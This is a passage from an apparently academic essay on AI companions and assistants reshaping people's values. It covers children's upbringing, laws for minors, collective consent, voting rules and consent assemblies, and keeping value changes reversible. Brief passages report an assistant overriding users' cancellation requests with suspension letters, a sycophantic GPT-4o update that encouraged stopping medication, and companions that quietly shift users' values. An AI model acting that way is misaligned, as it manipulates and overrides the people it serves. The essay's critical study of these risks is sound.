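Parents are also badly placed to notice gradual change. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and thirteen experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real conversations with AI characters. Parents tended to react to single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as sustained dependence. Value drift is a pattern that may contain no alarming event, so Mina's mother could read every conversation for signs of danger and find nothing.

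Some of these parents also feared that AI companions would promote values at odds with the family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behaviour and politics. The worry is understandable, but it shows that requiring a parent's permission can protect the family's way of life as well as the child. The gay man in Pettigrew's example was once a teenager in his religious community. A chatbot might have been his only way to hear about another kind of life, and if his parents had sincerely refused to let him use it, their refusal would have been a poor guide to his interests.

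### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". Adults may choose their religion, work and spouse. A small child cannot yet make these choices, but other people can take them away in advance. Someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would violate her right to walk down the pavement, even though she cannot walk yet. Feinberg therefore held that adults keep such rights in trust for the child.

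In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, describes the outcome as denying a fifteen-year-old the right to decide about her own education. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children.

Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three versions of the right:

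- The strong version protects, as far as is feasible, every option that the future adult might permissibly choose.
- The moderate version protects a reasonable range of options and skills.
- The weak version protects only the child's development into someone capable of choosing.

The strong version is too demanding, since a child can't spend the same hours practising the piano and learning to swim. The moderate version is more plausible, but Millum objects that Feinberg's argument gives no basis for deciding which options belong in the range.

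Millum also thinks the argument fails. It claims that because nobody may make certain choices for the adult Mina, nobody may make them for her now. But respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides at the time. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. Five-year-old Mina has not yet made any decision about her future. Feinberg's example is also misleading, because cutting off a child's legs injures her now and destroys an ability, whereas most upbringing only narrows her options. In a later article, *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum concludes that the child's interests and other familiar rights explain everything useful that a right to an open future was meant to explain.

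This criticism succeeds against Feinberg but does not refute the weak version. Millum thinks that version settles few disputes, because hardly anyone denies that children should become capable of choosing. People arguing about music lessons or religious schools can usually assume that children will become capable of this, but that is in doubt for Mina, whose questions an AI has answered since she was five. Whether she can make a hard decision without the assistant matters more than whether she could still become a violinist.

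### The grown child's verdict

At eighteen, Mina approves of her upbringing, but it is doubtful whether consent given after the act is valid, even for adults (see Section 3). Gunderson thinks it makes no sense to speak of future people consenting to what we do now. A right would also not protect anyone if we had to wait years to learn whether its holder would waive it.

Gunderson argues that only people who are able to consent have a right not to be treated without their consent. Otherwise it would be wrong to correct a gene that would give a future child Tay-Sachs disease, a devastating inherited illness. The same reasoning counts against the claim that shaping a child is wrong because she never agreed to it.

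Mina's approval is weak evidence in any case, since she would probably also have been happy with a childhood without the rabbit. A complaint would be stronger evidence, and Altman (2019), in *Taking Precautions When Shaping a Child's Values*, asks parents to plan for one. Altman compares instilling values to taking a risk on someone else's behalf, and says parents should judge the possible harm from the standpoint of the adult the child becomes, even if that adult rejects what they taught.

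In one of Altman's invented cases, religious adults with a secular education struggle to find a spouse, and secular adults without one struggle to find a job. The education reduces the share of children who stay religious from 85 per cent to 50 per cent. Withholding it therefore leaves 15 children in 100 at risk of lifelong unemployment, while providing it leaves 50 in 100 at risk of not marrying. Altman thinks that if these figures were right, most people would find it reasonable to withhold the education.

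A problem with Altman's test is that it becomes more permissive as the influence grows stronger, because the harm it measures arises only when the teaching fails. Suppose an AI tutor gave children no secular education and 99 per cent of them stayed religious. Only 1 child in 100 would then be at risk, so the tutor would pass the test more easily than the parents would. Altman allows that parents who successfully shape a child's values may still have wronged her by taking an unreasonable risk, but a system that hardly ever fails takes hardly any risk.

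Gunderson's own standard, which avoids this defect, is whether an intervention strengthens or weakens moral agency, meaning the ability to notice what matters morally, feel sympathy, give reasons and act on them. Gunderson applies it to genetic changes, approving of one that helped people control violent urges and rejecting one that deadened their empathy. The standard can also apply to upbringing. If a child could not imagine disagreeing with her tutor, that would count against the tutor, however contented she was.

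### How a society can change when no adult does

Children's values also shape what a society will care about later. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions in which they grew up and change relatively little afterwards. In 1970 surveys of six western European countries, far more of the oldest respondents put economic and physical security first than put self-expression first. Among people born after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal. In later surveys, the younger generations had not adopted their grandparents' priorities as they aged, so much of the change in these societies' values came from younger people replacing older ones who had died.

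Suppose a country has 60 equally large age groups of adults, from 18 to 77. In each group, 60 per cent of people value making their own big decisions for its own sake. Then children who grew up with companions like Mina's begin to reach adulthood, and only 20 per cent of them value this for its own sake. Each year one of these new groups turns 18, the oldest group dies, and no adult ever changes their mind.

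| Years | Age groups raised without AI companions | Age groups raised with them | Adults who value making their own big decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 15 | 45 | 15 | 50% |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 20% |

The majority is gone after fifteen years. A rule requiring adults' consent to any change in their own values would not have prevented this, because no adult's values changed. The effect would also be slow to undo. If the companions disappeared in year 15 and every new age group went back to 60 per cent, the total would stay at 50 per cent for another 45 years, until the first affected group died.

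Real generations differ less sharply, and adults do sometimes change their minds. The older people in this country have no right to make the young share their values, as the last section argued about culture in general, so any complaint would have to be about how the children came to hold their own. Inglehart explained the European change mainly by peace and prosperity, which nobody brought about in order to alter children's priorities.

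### Habit, teaching and aspiration

Much good upbringing starts before a child can understand its purpose. Aristotle held that we become just by doing just acts. A parent makes a four-year-old share her toys, and the child sees only later why sharing matters. The habit prepares her to judge for herself, as long as she can eventually ask for the reasons and reject bad ones. Mina's habit of consulting the assistant may leave her less prepared to judge if it takes away her chances to practise.

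Under what Callard calls the parental model, adults understand the value of an education and the pupil need not. Callard thinks this suits primary school, begins to frustrate teenagers, and is disrespectful to university students. Callard also thinks university students are not customers, because a good customer already knows what she wants, and students attend university partly to find out what they want.

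Callard's alternative is aspiration, which Section 1 introduced through Daniel and his jazz. An aspirant works towards a value that she grasps only in part, whereas someone engaged in self-cultivation changes herself to serve a value she already holds. Ines was cultivating herself in January, since she already valued her friends. Callard began a doctorate in classics hoping for little more than "a fulfilling life", and came to see the point of the subject by translating thousands of pages. *Proleptic Reasons* calls a person's reasons "proleptic" when she pursues a value knowing that her appreciation of it is still defective.

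Someone trying to acquire new values cannot give fully informed consent to what she will become. But she gradually learns more about what she is pursuing through her own work, and she can stop if it disappoints her.

Callard also recalls a teacher who would listen closely to a student's answer and then say only "Another sentence." An AI tutor could be built to do the same. The writing assistants in Section 2 instead finished people's sentences.

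### Parents and schools already do this

If it were wrong to shape a child's values without consent, every parent and primary school would be doing wrong. Defenders of AI companions can fairly add that children have long learned values from books, television and nannies, and that some parents teach cruelty. A patient AI tutor may treat a neglected child better than anyone else in her life does.

So the objection shows that lack of consent cannot be what is wrong with Mina's upbringing. Other differences between a parent and a companion may still matter. One is that parents often fail to pass on their values. Altman cites Pew Research Center surveys showing that between a fifth and two-thirds of Americans leave their childhood religion, depending on the religion. On most political questions, parents and children agree less than 70 per cent of the time. Children meet grandparents, teachers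 and friends who contradict their parents, which gives them room to make up their own minds. A companion that is with Mina at home, at school and in bed, and that adapts to her every day, could leave her much less room. If millions of children have the same companion, her friends may not contradict it either.

Parents can read a school's curriculum and argue about it at a public meeting, but an AI companion's lessons are private and different for each child. The companion's maker may also profit from the child's attention. Vosloo and Aptel (2025), in *Beyond algorithms*, an article from UNICEF's research office, warn that many platforms are designed to maximise engagement and that most of the children who use them never gave informed consent.

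None of these differences is inherent to AI. An AI tutor is much like a good textbook if it has published aims, is supervised by a teacher, sends children back to other people and earns nothing from extra hours of use. A boarding school that cut pupils off from outsiders would share several of the companion's faults.

### What researchers know about children

Children already use AI for questions close to their values. Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) reports survey figures from the charity Common Sense Media showing that 86 per cent of American children aged 9 to 17 interact with AI. Half had asked it for advice on decisions about their future or goals, and 37 per cent had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems.

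Younger pupils may be more trusting of chatbots. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built their own chatbots and rated how much they trusted them. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality warranted, while high-school students trusted the better-designed chatbots more. The researchers call this exploratory because the two age groups also worked in different settings.

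Long-term evidence is scarce and mostly concerns wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but reached only 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because these users had less contact with other people. The study did not measure values. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a 2025 study of teenagers using Snapchat's chatbot, questioned them only once, so it cannot show what effects the chatbot had. Section 2's experiment on moral ratings included only adults.

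*Conversational AI and Personal Growth* (2026) found almost no studies that followed people long enough to detect changes in identity. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 documents on children and AI, and that only about 5 per cent of the research dealt with relationships and attachment. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings about adults do not automatically apply to adolescents.

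More money would help, but it could not close the gap quickly, because nobody has yet grown up with such a system. A child who was five when ChatGPT came out in 2022 is about nine now, and the first people who started as early as Mina will not turn eighteen until the mid-2030s.

### Rules for minors

Legislators have acted without waiting for that evidence. California's governor signed Adam's Law in September 2026, and New York's governor signed a stricter law on 28 October. The table compares the text of New York's law, from the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), with California's, from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

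| Subject | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Banned | Companies must take reasonable measures against excessive flattery |
| Opinions and authority | The chatbot may not offer "personal opinions" or imply that it is an authority figure | No general ban, but it may not claim a special understanding of the child |
| Memory | It may not use personal matters from earlier sessions | Off by default |
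| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day by default |
| Parents' power | No exception for parental consent | Parents can change the defaults on memory, notifications and time |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

The two states treat proxy consent differently. California lets a parent decide about memory and time limits, but not about flattery. New York lets no parent waive any of its rules and voids contract terms that would do so. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) notes that another New York law lets parents lift limits on personalised social media feeds. This distinction is arguably justified, since a parent can see roughly what a feed contains but can hardly judge how years of flattery will affect a child.

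Neither law mentions changes in values. California requires companies to assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and discrimination, and Mina suffers none of these. New York comes closer by restricting several of the ways a companion could have shaped her. But a chatbot that offers no opinions can still influence a child through the facts it selects.

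New York's rules may also prevent useful feedback, since a tutor that is not allowed to voice an opinion cannot easily tell a child that she was unkind. Chatbots confined to research or technical help are exempt. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The European Union's AI Act also forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, but it sets the same threshold of significant harm as for manipulation (see Section 5), so it would probably not cover Mina either.

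Both American laws stop applying at eighteen, when many people are only beginning to find out what they care about. Extending parental control would be disrespectful, for the reasons Callard gives, but ending it all at once also has risks. Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, warns that too much protection can hold back a child's ability to choose, and describes "scaffolding", which helps children make their own decisions by building on skills they already have. Mina's assistant could have asked her at thirteen which decisions she wanted to make without it, then shown her that answer at sixteen and asked again, so that by eighteen she would at least have had some practice at refusing its help.

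## Collective deliberation and collective consent

New York's law on chatbots for children settled a question for the whole state that no parent could have settled alone. Nobody made a similar decision for adults before Ines's choir closed. The company asked ten singers individually whether it could coach them, but it never asked the choir or the town whether it could draw so many people away from the choir's Tuesday evenings at once. If it had asked, and the residents had agreed through a procedure they accepted, they would have given collective consent, which is consent a group gives as a group.

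Suppose the town council had held meetings before the company began to offer coaching there. Ines would have heard what the choir meant to Tomas, and he would have heard why she was tired of chasing promotion. She might then have asked for coaching that left Tuesdays alone. The residents could have refused the coaching or attached conditions to it, and the town's refusal would have protected the choir as one singer's could not. If the company broke a condition, the council could have demanded an explanation and ended the arrangement, whereas Ines could only have turned off her own assistant.

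Even so, Tomas would have had less control than a patient has before an operation, because he could have argued and voted against the coaching and still lost. Collective consent therefore needs a reason why people in his position should accept a result they opposed.

### Why a losing minority might accept the result

The most influential answer comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose view is summarised in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025). For Habermas, a law's legitimacy depends on how people formed their opinions and turned them into a decision. They should be moved by "the forceless force of the better argument" rather than by threats or bargaining power.

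Collective deliberation happens on two tracks. On the informal track, people discuss issues in cafés, unions and newspapers and find out what troubles them, without having to decide anything. On the formal track, parliaments and courts turn some of those opinions into binding decisions and give public reasons for them. If the informal discussion really reaches these institutions, and citizens can reopen a decision when they learn something new, those who lost can presume that the decision was reasonable, though perhaps mistaken.

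Real meetings fall short of this, since confident people talk more and others defer to them. But the account explains what would be wrong with a vote held without discussion, or with one that nobody could revisit. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) add that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect, a principle they trace to Habermas and the political scientist Robert Dahl. Under this principle, Tomas would have a say even though he has never used an assistant.

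Even if the company could predict from its records how the town would vote, the meetings would not be a waste of time. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make an argument about choosing research questions that also applies here. They imagine an AI that knows people's values perfectly. Even if it could forecast an election with certainty, announcing the forecast would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. People also form some of their values by deliberating, so before a meeting they may not yet have settled values to predict.

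Revel and Pénigaud go further and argue that a group has no single will for anyone to discover. They give an example of seven voters and three options, which could be three policies on coaching:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No rules | Some limits | A ban |
| 2 | Some limits | A ban | No rules |
| 1 | A ban | Some limits | No rules |

If the town counts first choices, "no rules" wins with four votes out of seven. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, "some limits" wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are reasonable, and the residents' preferences are the same in both cases. So the residents need to agree on a method before they vote, and the result is a decision they have made rather than a preference the town already had.

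### A precedent in medical research

Studies that affect a whole community have raised a similar problem, and research ethics has used community consent as a check on them. Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote about such protections in *Science* in 2000.

Individual consent can go wrong without collective deliberation and consent, as it did for the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, scientists from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, many of whom had diabetes and wanted to know why. The donors signed individual consent forms. Researchers later used the samples to study other subjects, including schizophrenia and ancient migration from Asia, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples to settle the tribe's claims.

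The donors could complain that nobody had told them about the later studies. Better forms could have fixed that, but a donor's consent to the use of her own blood still would not have been consent, on behalf of the whole tribe, to a challenge to its beliefs. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the tribe's consent was necessary.

Community consent of this kind adds to individual consent, so a researcher who has a tribal council's approval still has to ask each donor. The precedent is limited because it depends on a government that the tribe's members recognise. Ines's town has a council, but the hundreds of millions of people who use the same AI assistant have nothing comparable.

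### Deciding which options a group can accept

Discussion may end in disagreement, and the group then needs a rule. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Chris Dong and five colleagues proposed a family of such rules. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The rule then lists every option that has the group's consent. The list may include all the options or none, and the group decides separately which listed options to carry out.

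Dong and colleagues give three reasons for leaving an option off the list:

- Sufficient support: too few people find it acceptable. The group chooses the threshold, such as half.
- Minority protection: it would come at a disproportionate cost to a minority who are united against it.
- Decisively better options: everyone finds some other option acceptable, and at least one person finds this one unacceptable.

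Minority protection is the hardest to make precise. In their basic rule, the Disapproval Veto Core, a group of objectors can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and if the share of all the options that every one of them prefers to it is greater than

1 - (number of objectors ÷ number of voters).

Suppose ten residents consider ten possible rules for coaching, ranging from a ban to no limits. One rule would let companies coach people at any hour. Seven residents, who all use assistants, find it acceptable, so it passes a threshold of half. Tomas and two others find it unacceptable. Because they are three of the ten voters, they can block the rule, despite its majority, if all three prefer more than 1 - 3/10, or seven-tenths, of the options to it. With ten options, that means at least eight.

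To block an option on the menu of ten, the three people must all prefer the same eight options to it. Suppose each of them ranks coaching at any hour second from the bottom, but each puts a different option last. Each prefers eight options to coaching at any hour, but only six of these are the same for all three, so they cannot block it. The rule protects people who share an objection, but these three can never block more than the two options they like least.

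Under the basic rule, an option that hardly anybody accepts can survive if the objectors disagree among themselves. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides the number of objectors by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the number of voters. For coaching at any hour, this gives 3/7, or about 0.43, so the three objectors need to agree on more than 57 per cent of the options, and six options are enough. The table shows how the two rules treat groups of objectors of different sizes if everyone else accepts the option.

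| Objectors out of ten | Options they must all prefer (basic rule) | Options they must all prefer (weighted rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot block | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |

With six objectors, the weighted rule excludes the option whatever else they prefer, because fewer than half of the voters accept it.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on several sets of data. In one, from OpenAI researchers, people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, a simple majority rule approved an answer that a united minority was entitled to block, and in 52 the basic rule approved one that fewer than half accepted. The weighted rule made neither mistake, but it often approved a disputed answer when everyone accepted another. Adding a filter that removes such answers satisfies all three principles.

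The model starts from people's rankings, assumes they are honest, and does not account for how people formed them. The result also depends on who chooses the options. Suppose the company adds ten more options that Tomas and the other two objectors like even less than coaching at any hour. They still prefer the same eight options to coaching at any hour, but that is now eight out of twenty, or 40 per cent, so they cannot block it under either rule. A group that used this method would need somebody independent to choose the options.

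### Consent assemblies

A whole town can't realistically spend weeks studying AI coaching, but a group of residents could. Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", a group that organisers choose by lottery to decide on behalf of everyone affected. They designed it for decisions about personal data, and nobody has yet run one.

The design follows that of citizens' assemblies, which governments already use. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw between 30 and 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the members resemble the wider population in age, income and so on. For a consent assembly, Kyi and colleagues would also balance people's attitudes to privacy. The process would run as follows:

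1. A company or regulator submits a written request that explains what it wants to do and what the effects may be.
2. The members hear from the company and from independent experts, and question them.
3. They discuss the request in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator.
4. They accept it, accept it on conditions, or reject it.
5. A new assembly meets when the technology or the law changes.

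Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only the recommendations that at least 75 per cent of the members support. This threshold seems achievable, since in a study of citizens' assemblies that they cite, three-quarters of the proposals won more than 90 per cent support. If regulators or companies do not follow a recommendation, they should explain why. In one invented example, an assembly decides that websites may not sell their users' old photographs to an AI company.

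An assembly in Ines's town might have accepted the coaching on condition that the company reported every three months how many users had given up a club. The 75 per cent requirement would also have blocked the company from offering coaching at any hour, which only 70 per cent of residents accepted. But an assembly that needs a large majority both to agree and to refuse may do neither. A company already coaching people could then carry on, unless the law treated a deadlock as a refusal.

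Assemblies and voting rules can work together. Dong and colleagues suggest that a group could use their methods when its members still disagree after deliberating.

### What public exercises on AI have done

Governments, companies and researchers have already consulted the public about AI. OpenAI compared people's views with its Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). A panel of randomly selected Europeans gave recommendations to the European Commission after a three-month process, according to The Brussels Times (*EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). The British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published the results of a consultation on AI in healthcare that included public deliberative sessions. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, people discussed AI policy or let an AI do so for them (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic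 agents*, 2026).

| Exercise | Participants | Result | Was anyone bound by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | They agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time | No. Staff adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others |
| European Citizens' Panel | About 150 people from 27 countries | 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI among the topics | No. They will "inform" the European Commission's work |
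| MHRA | 760 written responses, plus the deliberative sessions | Strong support for monitoring AI after its introduction | No. The results feed into a commission's advice |
| Anthis and colleagues | 746 Americans | Most preferred speaking for themselves to having an AI represent them | No. It was an experiment |

None of these exercises asked whether companies may change what people value, and only some involved deliberation. OpenAI's project was a careful survey, but participants ranked answers alone without talking to one another, and the public had no power to refuse anything. The 80 per cent figure also depends on one of OpenAI's own models, which the researchers used to work out what the Model Spec implied in each case. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked with the participants whether its changes matched what they meant.

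Mushkani and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that invite people to take part but give them no real power. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), which runs from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. All four exercises belong around the middle of the ladder at best. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI, found that policymakers made little effort to reach a wide range of people and did not respond to their concerns.

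Ireland has combined public deliberation with binding referendums. Assemblies that included randomly selected citizens discussed same-sex marriage and abortion and developed considered proposals for the public. The whole electorate then voted on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes another way to give a small group's decision some force. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Developers could ignore them, but only models that followed one of them would qualify for federal contracts. But the council would only choose among texts that others had submitted, so those people would share its power.

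### When AI has already shaped the people who deliberate

By the time the town meets, half of its residents may have spent a year with the assistant. Their agreement would then be circular in the same way as Ruth's, whose assistant had helped to create the preference it later relied on. The influence they are voting on could also win over residents who would otherwise have objected to it, weakening the minority's power to block it. On the figures for minority protection, if the two residents who side with Tomas came to like coaching at any hour, nine of the ten would accept it. Tomas could then no longer block it under the basic rule, and under the weighted rule he could block it only if he liked it least of all ten options.

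Defenders can reply that the members of every assembly have already been influenced by something, and that deliberation only requires them to have been influenced in different ways and to be able to question one another. Organisers could ensure this by including people who do not use assistants, much as Kyi and colleagues would include non-users of a website in decisions about its data. Kyi and colleagues also cite research which found that elites have difficulty manipulating citizens' assemblies through framing. That is encouraging, but the influence of a year of friendly conversation with an assistant is harder to spot than the slant in a politician's briefing.

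The reply fails if nearly everyone has changed in the same direction. So the best time to ask a town is before a company introduces its product, when it can still consider the coaching from outside, as Ines could in January. If the product is already everywhere, organisers could at least invite witnesses from places that have not used it and show the members what residents said in earlier years.

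### When AI runs the discussion

AI systems may also take part in the deliberation by interviewing people, summarising what they think, drafting proposals or speaking on their behalf. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, each person tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. In one, they argued their case in a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then represented them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They thought sending an agent was almost as fair as speaking for themselves.

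A process can feel fair and still produce an unfair result. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later, as did those that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than another model. In a real assembly, a resident could therefore have less influence because she had a worse agent or had given it worse instructions. About 80 per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

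Participants also changed their own budgets after the discussion, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they had spoken themselves and 13.9 points when an agent had spoken for them. No group answered twice without a discussion, so some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. Deliberation is also partly meant to change people's minds. But all the other speakers in these discussions were artificial, so using this method to deliberate about AI influence would expose participants to more of it.

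Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries of public opinion should inform decisions but never be binding. People can see how officials count votes, but not how a language model weighs one person's contribution against another's, and they cannot hold the model responsible for the result. If officials came to regard the system as wiser than the public, people would find it hard to contest its summaries.

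The same authors see advantages in AI assistance. It could let far more people take part than a hall can hold, translate between languages and give shy people the same hearing as confident ones. Human organisers also have power, because they choose the experts and frame the question. AI could reasonably help to collect and summarise what people think, while the participants correct the summary and cast the votes. The company whose assistant is under discussion should not supply the software.

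### What a majority cannot permit

Even a well-run assembly has no authority to let a company change a particular person's mind. If 95 per cent of the town approves of coaching, the company must still ask Ines before it coaches her, just as researchers must still ask each donor. Minority protection would not secure this for her, because it gives people power in proportion to their numbers, and one person in a town of a thousand could not block any option on a menu of ten. The assembly should therefore never vote on an option that removes the need for individual consent.

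The proposal by Kyi and colleagues needs changing before it can apply to values. They want assemblies to set a default for everyone, with a right for individuals to opt out. For the data that websites collect, this could spare people hundreds of pop-up notices. But if coaching worked this way, the company could begin to change the values of somebody who had never said yes or no. Kyi and colleagues accept that collective decisions may erode individual choice, and present the opt-out as one possible remedy. The company should instead need each person to opt in before it tries to influence what they care about.

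The opt-out would not help Tomas, because he has no assistant to switch off. The coaching reaches him through his friends, and only a collective decision can address that. Ines's consent therefore covers what the assistant does to her, but the town's consent is needed for what the company does to the life its residents share.

If, as the liberal objection in Section 5 holds, a regulator should not limit how far honest persuasion may change Ines, neither should a majority of her neighbours. A vote to forbid people from trying to care less about promotion would be oppressive. But a town can set conditions for the company without deciding what Ines may value, such as requiring it to publish figures about clubs or to introduce the product gradually. A rule that kept Tuesday evenings free of coaching would restrict her slightly, much as limits on shop opening hours do, but she could otherwise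 spend her Tuesdays as she liked.

### People outside the room, and approval that can end

No assembly can include everyone a worldwide AI system affects. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Random selection does not fully solve the problem. Revel and Pénigaud report that usually only about 8 to 13 per cent of people invited to citizens' assemblies accept. Mina, who is growing up with an AI companion, could not take part in an assembly at age five.

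One reply is that a worldwide system does not need the same rules everywhere. A town can decide how companies may coach people there, and a country can set its own conditions. OpenAI says future work could produce several sets of defaults for its models, each reflecting different perspectives. This would leave out fewer people, but influence would still cross borders through films, friends and the internet.

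Another reply is that people who did not take part in the deliberation can speak later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that a government needs the continuing consent of the governed, so citizens must be able to object, and to revoke their consent, for as long as it remains in power. They think the same should hold for AI systems, and that most work on "democratic AI" has considered only the period before a system's release.

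One proposal is a permanent channel for reports from anyone who thinks an AI system has harmed them. The aim is to find patterns across reports, so no single report needs to prove anything. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way, and its records helped researchers establish that the rare heart inflammation that followed some COVID-19 vaccines mostly affected younger men.

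AI companies have sometimes responded to patterns of this kind without a formal system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Dai and colleagues think luck played a part, because the examples were funny or shocking and spread quickly. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI took no comparable public action.

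Slow changes in values are even less likely to attract attention. Ines would not report anything, because she is content. But Dai and colleagues would allow reports from people close to a user and from others the system affects. Ines's sister could report that Ines had become scornful of her, and Tomas could report that the choir was losing its members. If other choirs, sports clubs and political parties reported the same thing, the council would have evidence that no single user could provide.

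The council would also need the power to act on what it learns. A company that runs its own reporting system can ignore the reports, and an outside body can investigate but cannot change the software. The assembly that approved the coaching could make its approval lapse if, for instance, one club in ten reported a sharp fall in membership. The company would then have to stop coaching people in the town until a new assembly had met. This would prevent further losses but would not bring back a choir that had already closed.

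## Keeping changes in values reversible

The town would have done better to stop the coaching while the choir was still rehearsing and its former members still missed it. Several writers therefore judge a change partly by its reversibility, meaning whether people can still slow, stop or undo it. Ammann's test of legitimacy already covers whether a person can correct course while she is changing, and reversibility adds whether she can return to her earlier values afterwards.

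Keeping changes reversible is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on which values are best. Ines can recover her old values if the new ones turn out to be a mistake, and she loses little by keeping that option if they suit her.

### Being allowed to, being able to and wanting to

Ines has permission to go back if nobody forbids or punishes it. She is able to if she has the means, such as the skill, the time and somewhere to return to. A system can leave her permission and ability intact while removing her wish to go back.

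Suppose her choir survives the year. The company lets her switch off the coaching for free with one tap. The choir has kept her place, she is free on Tuesdays, and her voice is as good as ever. But all year the assistant has praised the evenings she spent elsewhere and has never mentioned singing. By December she thinks of the choir as something she did before she had a proper social life. So she will never switch off the coaching, even though the company can truthfully advertise it as fully reversible.

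Users may also be permitted to reverse a change without being able to. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let what they have learned about a user override her current request. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant responded to a decision to cancel by writing a letter of suspension instead. Three-quarters of the people who received this letter sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they had meant to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed their instructions. Open resistance at least lets users know that they do not yet have what they asked for.

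The ability to reverse a change in values also includes control over when the reversal happens. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from changes that a person can end when she chooses. Some effects of AI on values are like a cold, which is temporary but does not end when the person chooses. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of conversations of up to ten minutes, people's stated priorities moved towards personal concerns and had largely moved back by the next task. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but the participants did not reverse the change themselves, and someone who talks to an assistant every day may never have a long enough break for it to fade.

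Wanting to go back is the hardest of the three to turn into a requirement. A man who has got over a lifelong prejudice does not want it back, and nobody thinks this counts against the change. If a change were acceptable only while people wished to undo it, only bad changes would pass. A more sensible requirement is that a person could come to want what she used to value again if she had reason to. She would need to come across it now and then and be able to take seriously the people who still value it. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that AI systems that are unsure what a person really wants should preserve her future options and avoid narrowing her capacity to judge them. Ines's assistant failed this requirement because it never gave her an occasion to think about singing.

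### Asking a person twice

Deep brain stimulation can change people's choices, and doctors can switch it off. They use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, implanting a device that passes a current through part of the brain. The current can also alter mood and judgement, but most of these effects fade within hours once it stops.

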